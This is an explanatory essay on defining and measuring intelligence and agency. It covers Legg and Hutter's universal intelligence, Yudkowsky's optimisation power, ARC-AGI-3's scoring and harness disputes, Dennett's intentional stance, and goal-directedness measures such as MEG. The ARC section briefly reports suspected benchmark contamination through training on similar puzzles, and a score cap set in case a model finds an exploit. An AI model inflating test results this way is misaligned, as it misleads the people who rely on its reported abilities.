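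For the "wide range of environments", they take every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They multiply the agent's success in each one by a weight, 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and add up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its weight, so simple environments count most. The weight depends on how complex an environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there. A very complex environment is still very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

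### Two policies in three environments

As an example, an agent has two buttons, left and right, and acts in three environments that each last ten turns. The first gives a reward of 0.1 for every left press and the second gives 0.1 for every right press. The third gives 0.1 for every press that differs from the one before, and nothing for the first press. The shortest programs for these environments are 2, 3 and 5 bits long in this example, although real ones would be much longer.

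One policy, Alternate, starts with left and alternates between left and right whatever happens. The other, Learn, also starts with left, but repeats any press that earned a reward and switches after any press that didn't.

| Environment | Weight | Reward for Learn | Reward for Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pays | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Right pays | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Changing pays | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

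Learn scores about 0.378 (0.25 + 0.1125 + 0.0156), and Alternate scores about 0.216 (0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.0281). If we count a rock's inactivity as always pressing left, the rock scores 0.25 and beats Alternate, because the simplest environment happens to reward pressing left.

Legg and Hutter argue that summing over all computable environments ranks agents sensibly. A program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than one that acts at random. It also scores higher than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion, because Deep Blue can play only chess, and chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A program that remembers its last two actions does better, and one that also plans two steps ahead does better still. The planner can handle a playground slide, for example, where resting at the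 bottom gives a small reward every turn and climbing gives none until the ride down.

### Why the weights can't be equal

Equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to 1. They would be useless even for a finite set because, by the no-free-lunch theorem of 1997, all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem has the same weight.

For example, suppose a program sees the first two bits of a three-bit string and has to predict the third. The eight possible strings form four pairs that differ only in the third bit. The program makes the same prediction for both strings in a pair, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. It therefore gets exactly half of the strings right, whatever rule it uses. Learning from the past helps only if some continuations are more likely than others.

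Bruce Edmonds argued from this theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem assumes all environments have equal weight, whereas their measure weights them unequally. This answers Edmonds well, but it doesn't explain why simple environments should get the larger weights, since favoring complex ones would also avoid the theorem's assumption.

Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so Legg and Hutter conclude that people already see a preference for simple rules as part of intelligence.

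*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's idea of relating intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Intelligence tests support Legg and Hutter on how people use the word "intelligence", but the tests are weaker evidence about which environments an agent will meet, because people wrote them and chose simple rules for the answers.

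### Nobody can calculate the score

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ either. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this, but say that they were offering a definition and that tests can come later. They compare their definition to that of randomness. No finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random, and if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all.

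A practical test could run an agent in a large sample of environments and replace K with a quantity that is computable because it also accounts for a program's running time. Legg and Veness (2011) took up this task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and described it as not straightforward. José Hernández-Orallo had already made a similar test for sequences, called the C-Test, in which each question has a calculated complexity (continuing "a, d, g, j", for instance, has a complexity of 9). People who took it got plausible scores, but they only had to spot patterns, not act.

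### The choice of computer can change the ranking

The length of the shortest program depends on the reference computer. In the toy case, suppose a different computer has a built-in instruction for detecting change, so the third environment takes 1 bit, the first takes 3 and the second takes 4. The weights become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. Learn then scores 0.431 and Alternate 0.544. The policy that ignores everything now beats the one that learns, although neither the policies nor the environments have changed.

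Legg and Hutter knew this could happen. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs using a translation program of fixed length, so changing computers can multiply or divide a weight by at most a fixed factor. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference computer was simple.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. They used a slightly wider class of environments and shrank later rewards, but the measure is otherwise the same. A universal mixture, in their terms, is a combination of all the environments in which each has a weight above zero. If ξ′ is such a mixture, Υ_ξ′(π) is the score of policy π with those weights, and max Υ_ξ′ is the best score that any policy can get. Their result is:

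For any computable policy π and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture ξ′ such that Υ_ξ′(π) > max Υ_ξ′ − ε.

For any program, you can choose weights that bring its score as close to the maximum as you like. Leike and Hutter point out that this is true even of a program that does nothing, which would count as almost maximally intelligent under badly chosen weights.

They also proved that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that gets the highest possible score under the weights it is built with, can score near the bottom under different weights. For any such agent and any ε > 0, some other universal mixture gives it a score of at most ε while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε.

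The proof is short. AIXI has to start with some action. We can construct an environment that gives no reward forever after that action, and full reward forever after any other. We then give this environment a weight of 1 − ε and scale down all the other weights to fit into the remaining ε. If ε is 1%, this is equivalent to making every other environment's program less than seven bits longer.

These weights are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the computers behind their other examples unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily general-purpose computers simulate each other, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Another proposal is to require short translation programs to and from an agreed computer, but the measure then depends on which computer people agree on. Before 1848, a degree of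 temperature similarly depended on the choice of thermometer fluid. Thomson's absolute scale removed that dependence, but the measurement of intelligence has no equivalent.

For ordinary choices of computer, the formula probably ranks the rock, the thermostat and the bacterium in a plausible order. A thermostat's response to its input is fixed, so it does well only in environments that work like a heated room. *E. coli* keeps going while conditions improve and changes direction more often when they don't. This is roughly what Learn does, and it works in many simple environments. But before the formula can be applied to the bacterium, someone has to decide which of its signals count as its reward.

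Legg and Hutter score an agent's intelligence regardless of how it gets its results. A huge look-up table of prepared answers would be highly intelligent by their measure if it worked. They also object to including efficiency in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

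### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky does want to count what an agent uses up, but he starts with a simpler quantity that applies to a single outcome. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay from 2008, he assumes that we know which outcomes a system prefers and have some way to count the possible outcomes, or to say how likely each would be if nothing were steering. Then

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

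An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and one in the better half scores 1 bit. Suppose that, without a thermostat, a room would be equally likely to end up at any temperature from 0 to 40°C. A thermostat that gets it to within a degree of 20°C narrows the outcome to a twentieth of the range, which scores about 4.3 bits.

The calculation uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it avoids the arbitrary units of a utility function and lets us compare two systems with different goals. It also doesn't require a reference computer.

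The measure needs a baseline, and a rock's score depends heavily on which one is used. If the baseline is what would happen without steering, a rock that stays where it is scores zero, because it would have stayed there anyway. If the baseline treats every spot in a field as equally likely, a rock said to prefer its own spot scores a great many bits. Yudkowsky intends the first baseline, which gives the right answer for a rock. For a person or a bacterium, it is less clear what would have happened without steering.

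It also matters where the preferences come from. If we choose them after seeing the outcome, we can count any lottery draw as a success by attributing to the lottery a preference for exactly those numbers. Yudkowsky addresses this by treating such complicated preferences as very unlikely from the start, which again applies Occam's razor, this time to goals instead of environments.

In the comments on a follow-up essay, a reader named Toby asked about two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two outputs are acceptable and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the bits must form a music file that sounds nice. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, even though writing the music is harder.

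Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems trivial only because a person immediately thinks of a short program that does it. Someone who could only try outputs at random would find it harder than the music. His position is consistent, but it means that optimisation power measures how rare a good outcome is, not how hard it was to find. An engineer could get a high score by having a program print ten million zeros.

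### Resources, domains and wealth

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so he did not count a score on one task as intelligence. The "cross-domain" requirement excludes both the program that prints zeros and Deep Blue. But it also requires deciding how much weight to give each domain, a problem Legg and Hutter also faced, and Yudkowsky had no precise answer to it.

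"Efficient" means taking account of the resources used, which Yudkowsky suggested doing by dividing optimisation power by resources. Otherwise, natural selection might look as intelligent as human engineers because it has had 3.85 billion years to work. He thinks engineers would do vastly better with the same time and number of experiments.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that the division makes little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes the objection and largely concedes it. He imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same for both, but the second may well be much better designed. Each additional bit halves the size of the target, so a blind search needs about a trillion times as many tries to reach 80 bits as to reach 40.

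Hanson proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how a factory's output depends on its workers, machines and materials. For a mind, it would describe how output on some task depends on computing power, memory, time and features of the design. We could then ask how much the output rises when one of these increases and the others stay the same.

This better describes how performance depends on resources, and it doesn't force everything into one ratio. But it requires units for every input and output. Yudkowsky asks how to count the resources behind an essay that draws on a thousand memories, or the output of a program when a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing. An economist would use market prices, but Yudkowsky points out that those prices will be poor if the investors who set them have poor judgment.

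An outsider also cannot infer the correct relative values of resources from a mind's own choices. If a program values memory twice as highly as processing power, memory may really be more useful to it, or the program may be bad at using its processor.

Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Many pairs of minds would then have no ranking relative to each other.

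A further problem, which one reader pointed out, is that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. A rich person can get a one-in-a-million house by hiring a good architect, while someone equally clever with no money cannot. Another reader replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when someone buys a phone that clever engineers designed. That is a fair description of where the intelligence comes from, but to measure the buyer's own intelligence we would still have to subtract what the money did, which again requires a common unit for resources.

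Yudkowsky also wanted a definition that gives a number, works for minds very unlike ours, and lets us infer a system's goals from observation instead of assuming them. It should allow for creative shortcuts too. In real life, for example, a player who is losing at chess can snatch the opponent's queen off the board. He would have liked an operational test as well, but gave it up because he thought it conflicted strongly with some of his other requirements. A tester has to fix the rules of a game in advance, so a clever way around them will look like cheating.

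### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given a system's prior knowledge and experience. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can become skilled at almost anything, so its skill may only reflect how much of either its makers supplied. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent.

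The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the tests that implement this idea. In the first, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and that shapes have symmetries. Every puzzle has a different rule and gives few examples, so memory is little help.

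The best program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry scored 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles that take people about 300 seconds each, compared with 30 for the originals.

ARC was weakest at controlling for a model's experience. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the ones that worked, until little in the real test is new to it. The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. A high score could therefore mean either that a model learns quickly or that it had already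 trained on similar puzzles, a difference Chollet's definition was meant to capture.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that nobody outside the foundation should have seen. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. No one explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things. The later levels require what it learned on the early ones.

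Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that for each game, some people can solve it, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The foundation also checked that random play would rarely succeed, with a limit of one success in 10,000 attempts at a level. Completing a level at that limit amounts to about 13 bits of optimisation power. Introductory levels can be easier, and random play completes one of them about once in 355 attempts, which corresponds to about 8.5 bits.

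The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is the number of actions taken by a middling performer among the people who completed the level, such as the third-best of four or five. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Because the ratio of the baseline to the AI's actions is squared, blind experimentation lowers the score sharply. For the same reason, the foundation can stop a model after five times the baseline with little effect on its score, since even success at that point would add only 4%.

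Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If an AI matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the next two and fails the last, its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or about 32%. The final result is the average over all games.

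An AI that beats the baseline can score slightly above 100% on a level. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* limits the score to 115%, but the printed formula squares the limit, which would give 132%. The foundation set the limit in case a model finds an exploit that completes a 20-action level in two actions. Yudkowsky wanted a definition to reward this sort of shortcut, and the limit shows the conflict he described between respecting shortcuts and having a test that people can run.

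These rules are somewhat arbitrary, and the foundation changed some of them within weeks. When the test came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that models got no bonus for beating people and that the second-best of the ten players set the baseline. It listed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in third place, with 0.25%. In the foundation's April edition, Opus 4.6 was first, with 0.50%. Other changes may have contributed, and differences this small hardly matter when every model scores below 1%. But the choice of rules can affect rankings on this test, much as the choice of reference computer does in Legg and Hutter's measure.

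The score counts only actions that affect the game. A model can think for any length of time between moves, at any cost, so the test measures how efficiently it uses actions and ignores other resources. The score also doesn't account for what the model learned before it started playing. The designers try to control for that by making the games new, which is much easier than measuring prior learning.

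It is also unclear which ability the games test. The designers meant them to be difficult to reason about, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning. The foundation's best evidence against this is that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University built around it, so the model must have read that game's grid well enough. The same software didn't help at all on another game.

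### One model with two scores

This kind of software is called a harness. It passes observations to a model, passes the model's actions back, and determines what the model can remember from one turn to the next. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Harness | What the model keeps between turns | Score | Cost |
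|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to write down | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure and claims the model "saturates" the test. Many people then compared that figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got 7.8% with the standard harness. The fair comparison is therefore with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement.

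TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than it scored in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. For this model and these games, keeping earlier work made more difference than reasoning for longer.

OpenAI and the foundation had already argued about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of retaining Sol's reasoning and condensing its history. According to The Decoder, the official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. The foundation replied that comparisons are fair only if every company's model runs in the same standard setup.

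Both are right, because they want to compare different things. Someone who wants to rank models from several companies should hold the harness fixed, as the foundation does. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players kept their memories from one move to the next. Nobody would measure a person's intelligence by erasing their thoughts after every action and leaving them only their notes. The adapter's two features, as ARC Prize describes them, are also general and include no advice on how to play, whereas the makers of the Duke software designed it around particular games.

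So 62.7% and 99.9% are scores for two systems that share a neural network. Neither is the score of the network alone, which can't play unless something shows it the grid and carries out its moves. To apply a definition that assigns a number to "the agent", someone must first decide which parts of the system count as the agent.

A score of 100% is set at roughly what a middling successful player does on a first attempt, much as John Fowler set a point on his thermometer by the heat a hand could bear. So the 99.9% also doesn't mean that Astra is near the limit of intelligence, or even of skill at these games. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and near the top of the scale the test can't measure how much better it is.

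### Comparing a search with a blind one

ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number a human takes. A human baseline makes no sense for a bacterium or a regrowing limb, but we could instead ask how many times more tries a blind search would need to get an equally good result. In 2025, Chis-Ciure and Levin proposed this kind of ratio as a measure for living systems.

Its relation to optimisation power is simple in the ideal case where a blind search picks outcomes at random. An outcome in the best 1 of 1,024 takes such a search 1,024 tries on average. If a system finds one in 8 tries, the ratio is 128, which is 7 bits. In general,

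log₂ (blind tries / actual tries) = optimisation power − log₂ (actual tries)

This answers a complaint from one of Yudkowsky's readers, who noticed that optimisation power ignores the number of trials. It also treats resources more sensibly than Yudkowsky's method of dividing by them. Dividing gave the same score to his two minds, one of which achieved 40 bits with a trillion calculations and the other 80 bits with two trillion. If each calculation counts as one try, the first did no better than chance, because a trillion is about 2⁴⁰, while the second beat chance by about 39 bits.

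By this measure, a bacterium that reaches food in a tenth of the time that random tumbling would take has a ratio of 10. A rock doesn't search for anything, so it has no ratio. A thermostat has a ratio of only 2, because it picks the right one of its two outputs on the first try, while flipping a coin would take two tries on average.

The result still depends on what the blind search is allowed to try. The ratio is astronomically large if the search arranges cells at random, because it would practically never produce an axolotl's leg, but small if the search chooses at random among the few body parts that the animal's cells can already build. The cells can regrow a leg at the first attempt largely because natural selection did most of the searching over millions of years, and whoever calculates the ratio has to choose whether to count those tries.

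## Agency as the best explanation of behaviour

We can calculate a system's optimisation power only after deciding what it prefers, and some systems may not prefer anything. One influential proposal is that a system is an agent with goals when the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it has them. Researchers have since turned this proposal into calculations that a computer can carry out.

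### Predicting a chess computer

In 1971 Dennett asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. He described three methods, which he called stances.

In the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This could predict everything in principle, but it would take far too long with a chess computer. People mostly use the physical stance when something has gone wrong. *Intentional systems* (2023) gives the example of matches that fail to light because they are wet.

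In the design stance, the player ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will do what its designers built it to do. Someone with a copy of the program could predict the machine's behaviour by working through the program by hand. This method stops working outside the conditions the designers had in mind, for example if the computer is put in liquid helium.

A player who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as having beliefs and goals and acting rationally on them. She assumes that it knows where the pieces are and wants to win, then looks for its best move. She doesn't need to know anything about the program.

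*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises how Dennett later developed the idea. Dennett imagined Martians so clever that they could predict human society particle by particle. They would not need to think of people as having beliefs, just as an engineer does not need to think of a thermostat that way. But they would still miss a real pattern. If two children are pulling at the same toy, anyone who sees that both want it can predict a good deal from very little information.

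For Dennett, how well the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour is an objective fact, but whether anyone needs the stance depends on what other ways they have of predicting that behaviour. He thought having beliefs was nothing more than being reliably predictable from this stance. jbkjr concludes that we should ask how well the stance predicts an AI system's behaviour rather than whether the system "really is" an agent.

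### What a thermostat believes

McCarthy (1979) argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* that saying a machine has beliefs and wants is sometimes correct, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. Someone who knows that a booking program has the wrong date, but not how it stores dates, can hardly describe its state without saying what it believes.

McCarthy ascribed beliefs even to thermostats. A thermostat can believe only that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and has no beliefs about its own beliefs or about what heat is. He preferred to consider mental qualities one at a time, because defining a mind as having most of the human ones ends the discussion by ruling out every machine.

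Dennett agreed about the thermostat, but noted that its beliefs are only loosely connected to temperature. If you attach the same controller to a water tank or a train, "too cold" becomes "too low" or "too slow". This swap gets harder as a system gains more senses and more ways to act, because the system would have to change internally to keep working. Dennett saw no point between the thermostat and a person at which real beliefs begin.

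### Every behaviour has a goal that fits it

To credit a thermostat with desires, McDermott wanted an argument that didn't rely on the name of a variable. Successfully predicting the thermostat's behaviour from its supposed desires could provide one, but only if some systems could fail that test, and any system would pass a careless version of it.

Any system whose outputs follow a fixed rule perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 when the system does what its rule prescribes and 0 otherwise. For example, a thermostat whose broken sensor makes it heat the house all through July perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards doing so.

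Some goal fits any behaviour, just as some formula continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58, so finding a goal that fits does not show that the system is pursuing it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that any measure of goal-directedness has to avoid this problem. It could, for example, count complicated goals as less likely from the start, or consider only goals about something other than the system's own actions.

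### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system. One treats it as a "device" and states directly which outputs follow which inputs. The other treats it as an "agent" and states a utility function, leaving the reader to work out which outputs would maximise it. They count complicated goals as less likely.

Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the idea. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. For a thermostat, the device description ("if it's too cold, start heating") and the agent description ("keep the temperature near the setting") are about equally simple. For the neural network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the agent description is that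 it wants to win at Go.

To turn this into a number, Orseau and colleagues give every possible device a prior weight and ask how probable each one makes the observed behaviour. The weighted average is M_d. They do the same with every possible goal to get M_g. If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the most general version, the weight of a description is 2^(−length in bits), as for environments in Legg and Hutter's measure.

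### A thermostat with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a thermostat can switch the heater on, switch it off or open the blinds. The device description is "heater on below 20°C, otherwise off" and takes 11 bits. The agent description is "keep the room near 20°C" and takes 10 bits. Both descriptions allow for mistakes by giving the expected action a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05.

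We watch ten readings, and each time the thermostat does what both descriptions lead us to expect.

| | Weight | Probability of the ten actions | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | 1/2,048 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 | 0.00017 |
| Agent | 1/1,024 | 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 | 0.00034 |

The probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.00034 / (0.00034 + 0.00017), or about 67%. This figure comes entirely from the one-bit difference in length between the two descriptions. Ten thousand more such readings would leave it at 67%, because the predictions of the two descriptions are always the same.

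Suppose that the heater fails on a cold, sunny morning and the thermostat opens the blinds. Under the agent description, this had a probability of 0.9, and under the device description, 0.05, so the odds on "agent" rise from 2:1 to 36:1. This calculation expresses William James's test of whether something reaches the same goal by different means.

A longer device description could include the blinds. If the extra clause takes 6 bits, the longer description has 1/64 the weight of the short one, and including it lowers the odds in favour of the agent description to about 28 to 1. The longer description predicts just as well as the agent description and is only 7 bits longer, so the odds can never go above 128 to 1, however often the thermostat opens the blinds.

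The same limit appears when the devices include every possible program. One of those programs takes a goal as input and works out the best action. Combining this program with a goal turns any agent description into a device description that is longer by a fixed number of bits, and the evidence for an agent can never exceed that number.

Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But an agent description leaves out the work of planning, so the penalty would count the computation devices do but not the planning agents do, and everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of the goal twice. That may work, but they don't derive the factor of two. Whether a borderline case counts as an agent will depend on choices like this one.

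### Circles, walls and balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version on a triangle that moved around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it could respond only to its last move and to what was directly in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion possible fixed rules. If it was an agent, it had one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The program worked out the best moves for each goal and allowed for any rate of mistakes.

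Suppose the triangle moves right ten times in a row, down an empty corridor towards a balloon. If each move was the single best one for reaching the balloon, the agent mixture gives the sequence a probability of at least 1/44. The device mixture gives it 1/286 if the situation was the same every time. Both probabilities are far higher than under random guessing, which gives less than one in a million.

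In these results, a lower number means the description predicted the moves better, and a difference of 1 means a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
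| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The triangle that took almost twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon still counted as an agent, because it was unlikely to get there by accident. The triangle that changed its destination counted as an agent only because the program allowed for changes of goal. Without that allowance, its agent score was 92.1, which was worse than its device score.

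The method classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device. An observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the experiment didn't test that description because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals. Similarly, the random triangle had a 92% probability of being a device mostly because the method has only two categories and the device description was slightly less bad than the other.

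The result therefore depends on which goals and rules the observer considers, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative. But the observer is a program that anyone can inspect and rerun, so two engineers who use the same program will get the same answer, however lifelike the triangle looks to each of them.

The method should classify a rock as a device, but a bacterium is harder to classify. "It wants to reach the food" is a short description, but it predicts a straight path, and *E. coli* tumbles at random. "It tumbles less often while food is increasing" is almost as short and also predicts the tumbling, so given a detailed record of the bacterium's movements, the method would probably classify it as a device too.

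### Reading beliefs from a machine's states

Two systems that behave identically can work very differently inside. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume we know exactly how a system works and ask whether its internal states can consistently be read as beliefs.

They describe the system as a machine with internal states. Each input moves it to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and the state determines the output. The interpretation is separate from the machine and consists of an imagined world with hidden conditions, a reward for each action in each condition, and a map that assigns a set of beliefs about the hidden conditions to every state of the machine. This kind of decision problem, in which the decision-maker can't directly see the condition of the world, is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

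The interpretation must meet two requirements. When an input moves the machine from one state to another, the beliefs assigned to the new state must be those that Bayes' rule produces from the old beliefs and that input. The output in each state must also be the best action for someone who has those beliefs and wants that reward.

Biehl and Virgo give an example in which the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the world is in condition 1 instead of condition 2. Suppose the number is 0.5. The machine then outputs action 2, receives signal 1 and moves to 0.648.

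In the imagined world, action 2 leads to condition 1 with probability 0.5 if the world was in condition 1, and 0.4 if it was in condition 2. Before the signal arrives, the probability of condition 1 is therefore 0.45. Signal 1 has a probability of 0.9 in condition 1 and 0.4 in condition 2. Bayes' rule gives

(0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.405 / 0.625 = 0.648

which is the machine's new state. For the interpretation to count, every other possible step has to match as well, and Biehl and Virgo report that they all do. They took the best actions from a solution that the mathematician Edward Sondik had published in 1978.

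Nothing in the machine corresponds to the rewards, and it never receives any. The imagined world doesn't have to resemble the real one, because a machine can reason consistently from false beliefs about its surroundings. Since the beliefs and goals belong to the interpretation, Biehl and Virgo use "agent" to mean the machine and the interpretation together.

Requiring only consistency brings back the problem that a goal can be found to fit any behaviour. For any deterministic machine, we can imagine a world whose hidden state is a copy of the machine's own state, and where the machine is rewarded for whatever it does in that state. Both requirements then hold automatically, so even a rock can be interpreted as an agent that correctly believes it is a rock and is rewarded for lying still. Consistency rules out many interpretations, but we also need a reason to prefer an informative one.

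The definition would exclude many real systems, including people, because it requires exact Bayesian reasoning. Biehl and Virgo present it as one example of a precise definition and don't claim that all agents are rational.

They also take the machine's boundary as given. In an earlier thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) looked for patterns in which every part makes every other part more probable. Living bodies fit this description, since half a body is much rarer than a whole one, but soap bubbles fit it too.

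### How much a goal helps prediction

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it has a particular goal. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

The first step is to work out how something with that goal would behave at every level of skill, since it might be good or bad at achieving it. The prediction for each level is the most random policy that does that well, which avoids assuming anything more. When there is only one decision to make, this policy chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of *a*). At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β increases the best action becomes more likely.

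The second step is to pick the β that best predicts the real policy π, and to compare it with random guessing among the *n* available actions:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum covers all the decisions, and E_π is the average over what the system really does.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β gives a policy that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With natural logarithms, the average log probability of this policy's predictions is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit.

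A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score. A system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect, so a rooster scores zero for making the sun rise.

To avoid goals that fit anything, users of MEG choose which variables the goal may depend on and leave out the system's own actions. Otherwise, a language model that always gives the same output for the same input would get the highest possible but uninformative score for the goal of producing exactly that text.

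A rock can do only one thing, so its score is log 1, or zero. A thermostat that always makes the better of two choices scores one bit per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A bacterium that chooses between running and tumbling slightly better than chance would score a small fraction of a bit. These scores seem reasonable as measures of evidence, but they don't show that a thermostat wants anything as strongly as a hungry mouse does.

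MacDermott and colleagues also tried MEG in a small grid world where a program had to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal area from one square to four. The program still played perfectly, but its MEG score for that goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the program is trying to reach the goal.

### Ability and effort in language models

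Tom Everitt, who helped develop MEG, later worked on a measure that corrects one of its faults. A clumsy system that tries hard can get the same score as a skilful one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a system's tendency to use the abilities it has to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

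If random towers average 15 cm, a model's abilities would allow 18 cm and its towers average 17 cm, it scores 2/3.

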